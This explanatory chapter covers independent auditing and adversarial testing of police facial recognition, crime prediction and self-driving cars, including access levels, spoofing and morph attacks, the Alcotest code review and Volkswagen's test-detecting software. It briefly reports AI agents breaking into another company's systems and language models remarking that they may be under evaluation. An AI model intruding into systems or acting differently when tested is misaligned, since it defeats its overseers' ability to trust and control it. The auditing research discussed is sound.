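An independent tester needs access to the system or its output. The ACLU could test Amazon's Rekognition because anyone could open an account, and the ACLU's searches cost $12.33 in total. Clearview chose who could use its product, so critics could not repeat the test its panel had run. Journalists could check PredPol's forecasts only because they found the data on an unsecured server.

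An outside tester can usually count a face-matching system's mistakes using only a copy of the software that shows its similarity scores. The tester needs the developer's records, or time with the staff who use the system, to learn why the software makes mistakes or what police do with a match.

### Six kinds of access

The table uses the example of a police force that searches its custody photographs for faces caught on security cameras.

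| What the tester gets | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public claims only | Did the supplier's accuracy figure come from photographs like the ones police use? | Is the figure true? |
| Queries to a sealed system that returns only matches | How often does a search return a stranger at the current threshold? | Would another threshold treat groups more equally? |
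| Queries with scores and an adjustable threshold | Which threshold keeps false matches below one in 1,000 for every group? | Why does one group have more false matches? |
| Model internals and training-data records | Did the supplier train the software on too few older Black women? | When did the supplier learn of the problem? |
| Design documents and incident logs | Who knew about a fault, and what did they do? | How many mistakes did nobody notice? |
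| The live deployment with its staff | How often do officers act on a wrong match? | How common are errors too rare to occur during the visit? |

Showing testers the match scores takes the supplier little effort and can reveal a lot. The National Physical Laboratory had too few false alerts at Essex Police's threshold to compare groups. It found the large gap between Black and white women only by counting alerts at lower thresholds.

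Documents can reveal what the people responsible already know. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors of the most advanced AI models should see incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. The case is just as strong in policing. An outsider with a right to read police chiefs' papers could have learned of the bias in the national database 15 months before the public did. Logs can be incomplete, though, because police do not always record their searches.

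An outside tester may need access to more than one organisation. In Essex, a tester might need help from the police, the algorithm's developer and the company that supplied the system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of how the parts of an AI system work together and found that nearly 75% took an internal approach.

### Is it enough to query a sealed system?

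*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, which only lets testers query a system and see its outputs. Testers cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and will miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. They also cannot examine the system's components separately to find the cause of a mistake. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

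With "white-box" access to the model's internal numbers, a tester can calculate which small changes to a picture would most alter the result, instead of trying changes at random. Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Outside testers can find bias in facial recognition without looking inside the software. Testing this way, NIST found large differences in false positives between demographic groups, and the UK's National Physical Laboratory found bias in the facial recognition used with the Police National Database.

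A tester can estimate a facial recognition system's error rate without seeing inside it, on the modest assumption that the test faces resemble those the system will be used on. Pollsters make a similar assumption about their samples, and can estimate election results without knowing how any voter decided. Casper and colleagues are right that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee how a sealed system will behave without further assumptions. Sealed testing is much weaker at finding rare failures. If software never recognised anybody wearing a particular pattern, a million photographs of people in other clothes would not reveal it.

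In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) call black-box access the minimum an audit needs and ask when it needs more. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained 1,650 small classifiers whose average outputs differed between two groups by a known amount. Neural networks acting as auditors then estimated that difference from between 4 and 100 queries. For all but the smaller auditing networks, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

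In another experiment, the developer cheated by answering some queries with the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers detected the fake answers no better than chance, however many queries it made. The chance that it would rate a fake answer as more suspicious than an honest one rose from 50% to 58% on average when it had scores, and to about 69% when it had access to all the classifier's internals.

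These classifiers took only five numbers as input, so the percentages may not apply to facial recognition. The experiment still shows why it matters where sealed software runs. NIST runs it on its own computers, so the developer cannot interfere during the test. If the software runs on the supplier's servers instead, the supplier could send the tester's photographs to a better version than its customers get.

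Surprise tests under real conditions can also catch this kind of cheating. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the higher emissions in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road, without seeing the code.

For testing police face matching, a copy of the software with its scores is more useful than access to its internals. The internals and training records become important when testers find a result they can't explain. For example, only Corsight's training records could show whether unbalanced training data caused the difference in detection rates that the Cambridge study found.

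### What stops outsiders from testing

Some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results. Engineers call these bans DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Oracle responded by adding such a ban to its licence. In 2003 a New York court stopped the antivirus company Network Associates from using a similar clause. Police forces can avoid these clauses more easily than researchers can, by refusing to sign contracts that restrict testing or publication.

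Privacy is harder to deal with, because the most realistic test photographs show real suspects, and a police force cannot simply send millions of them to a university. Developers can instead send their software to whoever holds the photographs, as they do with NIST. Casper and colleagues describe another option, in which testers write their tests on a mock version of the model and data, then submit them to be run on the real model and data. An outsider could test the national database this way without seeing anyone's custody photograph.

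Uninvited testers also run a legal risk. Researchers in the United States have long feared that breaking a website's terms of use could count as a computer crime. A federal judge ruled in 2020 that doing so to study discrimination did not violate the main hacking law, and in 2022 the Justice Department said it would not charge people for good-faith security research. But a company can still sue researchers or close their accounts.

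*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing security flaws, or suspend their accounts. It argues that a company should not be the only judge of good faith, because the company could then withdraw protection from anyone whose findings it disliked. A follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and other colleagues, 2025), proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for sending reports to every company affected.

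These protections help people who already have access to a product. They would have helped the ACLU if Amazon had tried to block its test, but they would do little for someone who wants to test Corsight's software, which has no public website where researchers can sign up. That person needs a right to obtain the software, or a regulator who can obtain it for them.

### The developers' case for secrecy

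Developers have good reasons to limit access. A competitor with the model's internal numbers could copy years of work, and a criminal could use them to design a disguise. Even letting outsiders query the model carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used queries to work out details of a model or extract its training data.

Other industries let outsiders inspect sensitive sites and records while managing the risk of leaks. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors read confidential accounts under contracts and laws that penalise leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that AI companies could host testers in a secure room, or let them run calculations remotely on a model they cannot copy. They add that auditors may be a smaller risk than a company's own employees, whom competitors regularly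 try to hire. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes giving each auditor only the access the job requires. Auditors who examine the model would work in a room with no outside network connection, while those who check policies would see only ordinary company documents.

Confidentiality rules should keep the code and photographs secret but leave the tester free to publish conclusions. Otherwise the company can decide what the public learns. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

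### The breathalyser source code in New Jersey

New Jersey's courts have faced many of these problems in cases about breath tests. Twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged a machine called the Alcotest 7110. Its maker, Draeger, at first refused to reveal the source code, so experts could test the machine only by giving it samples with a known amount of alcohol. In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (Hoens, 2008), the state's Supreme Court saw "considerable force" in the argument that a machine's inner workings matter little if it keeps measuring known samples correctly. The court had the code examined anyway because constitutional rights were at stake.

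Soon after Draeger joined the case in March 2007, the New Jersey Supreme Court set the terms for reviewing the breath-test code in *State v. Chun* (2007). The code went to an independent software firm, not to the public. The defendants proposed the firm and had to pay it. Draeger could object and suggest another, and a court-appointed judge would choose if the two sides could not agree. The firm had 90 days to report on whether the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests. Draeger also had its own firm review the code, according to a defence lawyer quoted in Slashdot's *Court Orders Breathalyzer Code Opened, Reveals Mess*.

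The defendants' expert reported thousands of programming errors, but the court found only one that could produce a wrong result. The machine measures each breath twice, with infrared light and with a fuel cell. If the readings from two breaths are too far apart, the driver gives a third, which makes six readings. The program had space for only four, and storing the extra ones corrupted the fuel-cell reading from the second breath. If that reading was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead.

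Suppose a breath-testing machine takes two readings from each of three breaths: 0.095 and 0.096, then 0.081 and 0.079, then 0.082 and 0.083. The readings from the first breath disagree with the rest, so the machine should take the lowest of the other four, 0.079, and cut it to two decimal places, giving 0.07. Because of the error, it reports 0.08, which is enough for a conviction.

The court thought up to 5% of drivers might ordinarily need to give a third breath sample. New Jersey had doubled the permitted gap between readings, so fewer drivers gave a third sample and the error had less effect. The court also rejected the wider gap.

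Testers who couldn't see the code would have found this error only if they had thought to simulate three breaths that disagreed in this way, whereas a programmer reading the code could see that it put six readings into four spaces. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument about rare failures. But the court dismissed most of the expert's other criticisms as matters of style or theory, so a long list of flaws in the code is weak evidence of how accurate a machine is.

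The court held that the machine was reliable on certain conditions. The state had to recalculate every three-breath result and have the software corrected. From then on, only Draeger could change the code, every printed result had to show the software version, and the state had to tell the public and the state bar association exactly what each revision would change. The judgment explains the error in detail without printing the code, so reviewers' findings can be published without revealing a trade secret.

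The state was slow to make the corrections. In 2013 it asked to keep using the old version, saying the new one would make its database of results unusable (Midpage, *State v. Chun*, 2013). The court again ruled that the test was reliable (Claims Journal, 2013).

The code review also could not prevent mistakes by the staff who maintained the machines. In the 2018 New Jersey case *State v. Eileen Cassidy*, the court excluded results from machines that had not been calibrated with a thermometer traceable to NIST's standards. More than 20,000 tests were in doubt. The thermometer was the only temperature check in the procedure that did not rely on Draeger's own equipment.

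When a defendant challenged the next model, the Alcotest 9510, the court appointed a judge in May 2023 to examine its reliability, but the parties spent more than two years disputing who should pay the defence's experts. After the court refused to make the state pay, the defendant withdrew, and the court dismissed the case in December 2025 without ruling on reliability, according to *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters* (Blee, 2025). Two consultants had already reviewed the 9510's code and expressed serious concerns, but their report was no longer available for intellectual property reasons, according to *Alcotest 9510 source code flawed, challenged in courts* (2018), an article by the law firm Dolan + Zimmerman LLP.

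New Jersey prosecutors must now give defendants 15 documents about the certification of Draeger's Alcotest 9510 breath tester in every case. But defendants must subpoena Draeger for any results it holds from tests it ran while repairing a machine, according to a state memo posted as *NJ Attorney General Memo to Prosecutors* (Hilton, 2026).

In June 2026 the same court considered facial recognition in *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026). Jersey City police had run a search on a murder suspect's Instagram photograph and received two lists of ten possible matches. One list ranked the defendant, Tybear Miles, eighth, and the other had five images of him in the top five places. The court ordered prosecutors to disclose the software's name, maker, version and error rates, and how police had used it. It did not require them to disclose the source code unless the defence could show a particular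 need for it. Those priorities are sensible because the lists of other candidates are more likely to help a defendant than the source code.

### Is the tested version the one in use?

In Miles's case, prosecutors may struggle to identify even the version of the software used, because the state police had no record of the search. Without knowing the version, nobody can tell whether a published accuracy test applies to that software.

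A tester can check whether two copies of a program are identical by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from the files. Changing anything in the program produces a different hash. The tester publishes the hash of the version it tested, and an inspector calculates the hash of the program on the police computer and compares the two.

This doesn't work well if the software runs on the supplier's servers, because the tester would have to rely on the supplier's own word. The tester can instead keep a secret set of photographs and run them through the live system from time to time, using an ordinary police account. If the scores match those from the original test, apart from tiny rounding differences, the software is very probably the same. The tester must also check the threshold and the size of the watchlist, since police can change both without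 changing the software.

Repeating every test after every update would be wasteful and could discourage police from installing security fixes. If an update leaves the scores on the secret photographs unchanged, the old accuracy results should still hold. If the scores change, the tester should run the updated software on stored images before police use it on the public, because an update that improves average accuracy can still make results worse for one group. The tester can reuse old video, as the National Physical Laboratory did for Corsight, so no new volunteers are needed.

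If the tester saved the original scores, a new threshold or a longer watchlist may require only recalculating the results. New cameras or a different kind of site require another test on the street. If Essex Police resumed deployments with the version its supplier had changed, it should have had the laboratory test repeated first.

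## What should adversarial testing cover?

A tester with a copy of the software and a desk at the police station still has to decide what to try. Ordinary accuracy tests try what usually happens. If condition *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the test and the system fails in a share *eᵢ* of those cases, then

average error = Σ *pᵢeᵢ*.

If a system fails every time under a condition that makes up 0.1% of the test, that condition adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the average error rate. But an attacker can create that condition on purpose and succeed every time, so only the largest *eᵢ*, the error rate under the worst condition, matters to them.

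ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing whether a system can spot fakes, shows how a system with a better average can be less secure. In its example, testers try ten types of fake on two systems, 100 times each. System 1 catches 90% of the fakes and System 2 catches 85%. But System 1 catches every fake of nine types and none of the tenth, while System 2 catches 85% of every type. Once attackers learn about the tenth type, they can get past System 1 whenever they like, unless something else keeps that type out.

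Adversarial testing should cover difficult conditions as well as deliberate attacks. Fog, a crowd or a child running out from behind a bus can make a system fail even when nobody is trying to fool it. Testers have to create such conditions deliberately because they seldom occur in a short trial. A developer may also have fitted the product to the test, knowingly or not. To detect this, testers have to change the test without telling the developer how.

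### Spoofing and merged photographs

A presentation attack, or spoof, is an attempt to trick a facial recognition system with a mask, a printed photograph or something similar. The attacker may be an impostor, who wants to be recognised as somebody else, or a concealer, who wants to avoid being recognised, as a wanted person passing a police camera would.

The ISO/IEC method uses two error rates: the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), which is the share of attacks of one type that the detector accepts as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), which is the share of genuine faces that it rejects as fakes. Testers calculate the APCER separately for each type of attack and report the most successful type at a given level of attacker skill and resources. ISO/IEC warns that these rates do not carry over to new types of fake, and that a more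 skilled tester may get a higher APCER. An APCER of 5% therefore proves that the attack can work, but a real attacker might succeed more often.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's tests of 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images of nine types. The table gives the lowest share of attack images that any algorithm missed when it wrongly rejected 1% of genuine images. The best algorithm differs from row to row.

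| Type of attack | Missed when looking for impostors | Missed when looking for concealers |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Unnamed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Unnamed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Unnamed type 4 | 13% | 62% |

The leading algorithms stopped the familiar fakes almost completely, but the best of them missed 62% of one type that people hiding their identity might use. Another algorithm could catch 99% of that type, but only by rejecting 19% of genuine images. That error rate would be impractical for police scanning a shopping street, since they could not stop about a fifth of the people there on suspicion of wearing a disguise. Combining the scores of four algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm on most attack types, which suggests that different products miss different attacks.

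The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set its pass marks before its latest tests of products that verify people's identity remotely from a selfie. Ten of 16 products met every threshold for matching a selfie to an identity document, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Products did much worse at detecting spoofs. Only one of 12 passive products, which require no action from the user, met the threshold for missed attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Three of six active products, which require the user to blink or move, met it. Police cannot rely on passers-by to blink for a street camera, so the passive results are more relevant to them, although DHS did not test street cameras.

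A morph is a single picture made by using software to blend two people's faces. If a passport office accepts one, both people may be able to travel on the same passport. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that five leading developers' ordinary miss rates fell markedly over seven years, while their vulnerability to morphs fell little, if at all. One likely reason is that an algorithm that tolerates differences between two photographs of the same person will also tolerate differences between that person and a morph containing their face.

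Specialised detectors do better, at least on morphs made with software they were trained on. NIST says the best single-photograph detectors catch up to 100% of these morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%, but that can fall to well below 40% with unfamiliar software. Detectors that also have a second, trusted photograph are more consistent, and the best catch 72% to 90% of morphs.

Even those detectors may be hard to use. Suppose one passport application in 10,000 contains a morph, and a detector catches 72% of morphs but wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs. Among a million applications, it would catch 72 of the 100 morphs and flag about 10,000 honest applicants. Mei Ngan of NIST sensibly suggests running such detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

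Testers also need to cover images that an attacker feeds directly into the system, bypassing the camera. Ngan and colleagues left these out in 2023, but NIST's revised identity guidelines now include requirements for detecting them, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

### Poor light, crowds and bad images

Rare natural conditions can be as damaging as an attack. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) photographed 634 volunteers with three phone models and tested the pictures on nine commercial spoof detectors. All the volunteers were genuine users, so any rejection was a mistake. The suppliers had set their products to reject about 1% of genuine users, and the researchers allowed 3% on the worst phone.

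Seven of the nine products passed in office light with staff helping. Four passed when volunteers took their own pictures with an automatic app, and only one passed in light of 20 lux or less, roughly that of a street at night. One product rejected nobody in office light on any phone, but in low light it rejected 66% of users on one phone and 4% on another. A buyer who saw only the office result would have thought it one of the best.

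This was a test of spoof detectors, and face matching may cope better with the dark. But police software has had little testing of this kind, and its detection rate differed by several points between two sunny days on the same London street. An adversarial test should include dusk, rain, dense crowds and people looking down at their phones. For retrospective searches, it should include blurred pictures and group photographs like those inspectors found police submitting. Testers shouldn't choose the bad pictures by an automatic quality score alone, because Singal (2026) reports in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* that low scores do not always predict matching failures.

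Testing should also cover combinations of conditions. Five factors, such as light, crowding, gaze, headwear and the age of the watchlist photograph, at three levels each make 243 combinations, too many to stage in a street. A well-chosen set of 11 can include every pair of levels from any two factors at least once. That would catch a system that fails on old photographs at dusk, but it might miss one that fails only when the person is also wearing a hat.

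### Finding the situation a car handles worst

Developers of self-driving vehicles can stage rare conditions far more easily, because a simulator can run thousands of versions of the same scene. Engineers take scenes from road recordings, crash reports and traffic law and turn their details into adjustable settings, such as a pedestrian's speed or the position of a parked van. A tester who worked through the rules of the road would have included a stopped school bus before Waymo's cars encountered one in Austin.

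Choosing the settings at random wastes most of the runs. If a fault appears only within a tenth of the range of each of five settings, random testing will hit it on average once in 100,000 runs. A search program instead scores each run by how close the car came to a collision, changes the settings slightly, keeps the changes that brought it closer, and repeats until it finds a crash or stops making progress.

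A simple case shows what such a search can find. A car travelling at speed *v*, with a reaction time *r* and braking at a rate *a*, needs a distance of

*vr* + *v*²/2*a*

to stop. At 30 mph (13.4 metres a second), with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 7 metres per second squared, that is about 20 metres. Add a one-second delay like the one Uber had programmed and it becomes 33. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, both versions stop, and at 10 metres neither can. Only between about 20 and 33 metres does the delay cause a collision. A track test at a single round distance could easily miss it, while a search would home in on that range.

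The search for failures needs limits, or it will mostly produce crashes that no driver could avoid. It can also show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen. To estimate that, University of Michigan researchers trained simulated drivers to behave dangerously at critical moments, then weighted the results by how rarely real drivers do so. They reported in *Nature* in 2023 that this method measured crash risk 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. The estimate still depends on how well the simulator imitates sensors and people, so testers should repeat the worst cases on a track with a real car and a dummy.

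### Do laboratory attacks work on real cars?

Researchers have repeatedly shown that stickers or printed patterns can make image recognition software miss a road sign or detect one that is not there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently misled one commercial car in real driving. It did not establish how many other cars were vulnerable.

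Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published methods of hiding stop signs and speed limit signs from four popular car models. They designed the attacks on publicly available software, as an outsider would have to, and tested 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. Twenty-eight had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But the other two worked every time against the function they affected, so the low average understates the risk to owners of that model.

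Much of the difference probably comes from memory. Once these cars detect a sign, they keep it in memory until they have passed it, so an attacker has to hide the sign every time the car could detect it. If a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign, an attack with a 90% success rate on each has only a 12% chance of hiding the sign all 20 times. Making the car detect a false sign is easier because one success is enough. Over 20 attempts, an attack with a 10% success rate has an 88% chance of working at least once. Laboratory figures can therefore overstate the risk from hidden signs and understate the risk from false ones, so regulators should ask for tests on the whole vehicle.

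Wang and colleagues tested driver assistance systems. Robotaxis often also have detailed maps and laser sensors, which should make a missing stop sign less dangerous, but testers should check this rather than assume it.

### False and missing crime reports

People can corrupt the crime records that predictive policing software uses. Residents can make false reports, and officers under pressure to meet targets can leave crimes out. Britain's police inspectorate estimated in 2014 that forces in England and Wales were failing to record 19% of the crimes people reported to them.

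A tester can measure how missing or false crime reports change patrols by altering a copy of last year's records. In one test, the tester removes a fifth of the reports from a single neighbourhood and counts how many patrols that neighbourhood loses. In another, the tester adds invented reports until a quiet street appears on the day's map, and counts how many were needed. Very few may be needed if the software responds strongly to recent crime. In the worked example of PredPol's method, a single burglary report was enough to rank one square above another whose background rate was four times as high, and a false report would have had the same effect.

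Testing for feedback requires a simulated town, because the tester cannot know every crime in a real one. In the earlier example of two streets, patrols stayed wherever they started because police recorded more crime there. The tester can give one simulated street more crime than the other, start patrols on the street with less, and require the software to identify the street with more within, say, six simulated months. Police cannot use this test to measure how strong the feedback loop is in their own city, because recorded crime is too incomplete, but they can use it to rule out a product that never recovers from a bad starting point.

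### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Police and suppliers often describe human review as the safeguard against a wrong match, so an adversarial test has to include the reviewer. The average person gets 10% to 30% of comparisons between strangers' faces wrong, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The participants first decided alone whether each pair matched, then saw a simulated system's answer and decided again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% alone to 78.9% with its help, but they would have done better by always agreeing with it.

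A reviewer is there to catch the system's errors, so agreeing with it is no use when it is wrong. The system gave 774 wrong answers, and in 138 of those cases a participant who had been right switched to the wrong answer. Time pressure did not clearly make this worse, but with only two system errors at each speed, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The participants were also untrained, and the faces had disappeared by the time they saw the system's answer, so an officer who can look again might do better.

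Experience alone doesn't seem to make people better at checking a facial recognition system's matches. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave participants lists of similar faces produced by a passport-screening system. Participants made errors on more than half of the searches for adults, and trained passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners reliably do better, but few of the people who handle matches have their training.

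People who review face matches lean towards whatever answer they have already seen. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) found this in 376 volunteers, and it made no difference whether they thought the answer came from a computer or a person. A later experiment, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022), found that the algorithm had more influence when the faces were masked, which is also when they are hardest to compare.

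Better software may even make people worse at catching its mistakes. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people missed 25% of mismatches when half of all pairs of faces were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. In Essex, about one alert in a hundred was wrong. If the same effect holds on the street, officers who have seen dozens of correct alerts in a row are more likely to miss a wrong one.

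Airports test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans and counting how many they notice. A tester could similarly give facial recognition reviewers wrong matches, using volunteers' faces, and reveal each one before an officer stopped anybody. This would measure how well reviewers catch errors during a normal shift, when they are tired and expect the machine to be right.

### Products that recognise the test

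Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product built to pass a test. Their software reduced emissions when it detected laboratory testing. It used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns while the car runs on the laboratory's rollers.

Road tests exposed the fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had hired West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads, expecting good results. The researchers tested three cars with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had passed tests in California's laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the equipment and the driving did not explain the Volkswagens' high readings.

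Volkswagen blamed technical faults for the excess pollution and recalled the cars in December 2014 for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars, found that they still polluted too much, and kept changing its tests to find out why. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next year's models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used in the deception.

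Nobody has shown that a facial recognition or self-driving company has done this, but a product can become tuned to its test without any deceit. Developers train on public collections of spoof images, so a good score on those images may show only that the software was trained on them. The morph detectors whose scores fell from 100% to below 40% on morphs made with unfamiliar software had the same weakness. Some language models write during an evaluation that they may be undergoing a test.

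### What a regulator can specify

The requirement "the supplier must carry out adversarial testing" is too vague to enforce, since a supplier could meet it with one afternoon's work. The regulator should appoint a team independent of the supplier and set an attack budget that specifies how many people will attack the system, for how long, and with what access and equipment. If the team finds nothing, it can report how much effort the system withstood. Finding nothing after a week's work by two people with no access to match scores is much weaker evidence than finding nothing after three months' work by specialists who could see them.

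Certification rules can specify exactly how much adversarial testing is required, as those for login devices do. Under *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2023), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, a laboratory tries 14 types of fake on 15 people, ten times each, for a total of 2,100 attempts. The laboratory must design four of those types for the particular product. At the stricter certification level, no type may succeed more than 7% of the time, so a low average success rate cannot hide a weakness to one type.

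A 7% limit is looser than it sounds because attackers can try again. If a device allows five attempts and each has an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker gets in about 30% of the time. The FIDO Alliance also has the laboratory send its recipes to the supplier well before the test, and only the supplier may release the report. These terms may suit a voluntary scheme for phones, but a police system needs stricter ones.

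The regulator should publish the pass marks and the broad kinds of attack, so that developers know what they have to withstand, but keep the actual images, scenes and dates secret. It should replace some of them each round, since developers can learn something even from a pass or fail. Developers can still prepare for poor light in general, although they may complain that they can't prepare for a secret test. The secrecy should stop them from preparing only for the particular poor light in the test.

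When the team finds a serious fault, the developer should have a deadline for fixing it, and use should stop in the affected conditions until the fault is fixed. After the repair, the team should test new variants of the same attack and repeat the older tests in case the repair has broken something else. Volkswagen's recall and Waymo's first school bus update both show why it isn't enough for a developer to say it has fixed a fault.

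Police and suppliers object that publishing successful attacks will help offenders. This is a good reason to withhold instructions, particularly for faults that nobody can fix quickly, but a poor reason to withhold results. Ngan and colleagues used only attacks that were already public, named every developer, and gave error rates for every type of attack, but described only the types that several developers could stop. This let buyers see that a product had a serious weakness without telling offenders much about how to exploit it.

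DHS replaced the names of the products it tested with codes, so the public learned mainly about the suppliers that chose to announce good results. Wang and colleagues also withheld the names of the four cars. Outside researchers may have good reasons for doing this, but a regulator deciding whether police can use a system on the public should publish the product's name and failure rates. It can give the details of the attack to the developer, the police forces that use the system and the next team of testers.

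## What do today's rules require before rollout?

In the European Union, a driverless car needs a public authority's approval before sale. Britain will require approval too once its Automated Vehicles Act takes full effect. In the United States, the maker certifies its own car. Rules for police systems are mostly weaker. As of December 2026, no law in force in Britain or the EU requires police to have an outsider test new facial recognition or crime prediction software before using it on the public. The EU has passed a law that will sometimes require an outside assessment, and Britain has promised one. Virginia already sets a pass mark for police facial recognition, but the mark is badly designed.

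### Self-certification in the United States

American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes, lamps and crash protection. NHTSA, the road safety agency, does not approve a model before sale, but it can investigate afterwards and force a recall. The Congressional Research Service says the standards mainly assume a human driver. None of them covers how well a driverless car's software drives, so a car can meet them all even if it fails to stop for stopped school buses.

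A company that installs driving software in an ordinary car, with a steering wheel and pedals, needs no federal permission to run it as a driverless taxi. If the company leaves out the pedals, it has to apply for an exemption, because federal safety standards require them. To get one, the company usually has to show federal officials that its vehicle is about as safe as one that complies. An exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Nuro, which made small delivery vehicles, received the first exemption for a driverless vehicle in 2020.

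Even that check may soon matter less. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars. In July, NHTSA's head said the agency would "absolutely" consider doing the same for steering wheels, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). These changes would let more companies start without showing the government any evidence, though they make engineering sense because a driverless car has little use for pedals or a steering wheel.

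The government is also working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road in response to recent mishaps, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such a rule could close the gap in the standards, but under current law each maker would still certify that its own cars met it.

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review a company's safety case and how it manages safety. The Congressional Research Service reports that the agency had completed only one rule on automated vehicle technology by March 2026. The existing duty to report crashes applies only once the cars are on the road, and Cruise's penalties for breaking it were small.

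California requires more. A company needs separate permits from the state's motor vehicle department to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and to offer its cars to the public. It also needs permission from the utilities commission to carry paying passengers. When it applies to open its service to the public, the company describes where and when its cars can drive, summarises its tests, and certifies that it is satisfied the cars are safe. The department can refuse the permit, or suspend it later as it did with Cruise.

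California can refuse to let a company deploy self-driving vehicles, but it bases that decision largely on evidence the company supplies. The state has no test for the software equivalent to the driving test that a 16-year-old must take with an examiner in the car before getting a licence.

### The SELF DRIVE bill

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would require makers to write a safety case before selling a driverless car. The safety case would set out the claims, arguments and evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. It would have to describe the hardware, the conditions the car can handle, the methods used to find hazards, and the acceptance criteria. It would also have to explain how the car responds to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses.

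Sidley's legal analysis *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the bill would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of autonomous vehicles. Uber's test programme had no formal safety plan when its car killed Elaine Herzberg. Under the bill, a company without such a plan could not legally sell its system.

The main objection is that nobody outside the company would have to read the safety case. Adam Raviv of Sidley observed that under the draft, the company would certify it itself, according to Smart Cities Dive. In the version introduced in February, the company gives the document to NHTSA only on request. The company also sets its own acceptance criteria, so it could comply by choosing an easy one and passing it. The bill does not require an outside assessor to repeat any of the company's tests.

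Supporters can reply that all American car safety works this way, and that NHTSA could hardly approve every software update in advance. A written case would also let investigators hold a company to its claims after a crash. That would improve on the current situation, but it would help more with assigning blame than with deciding whether a car should be on the road.

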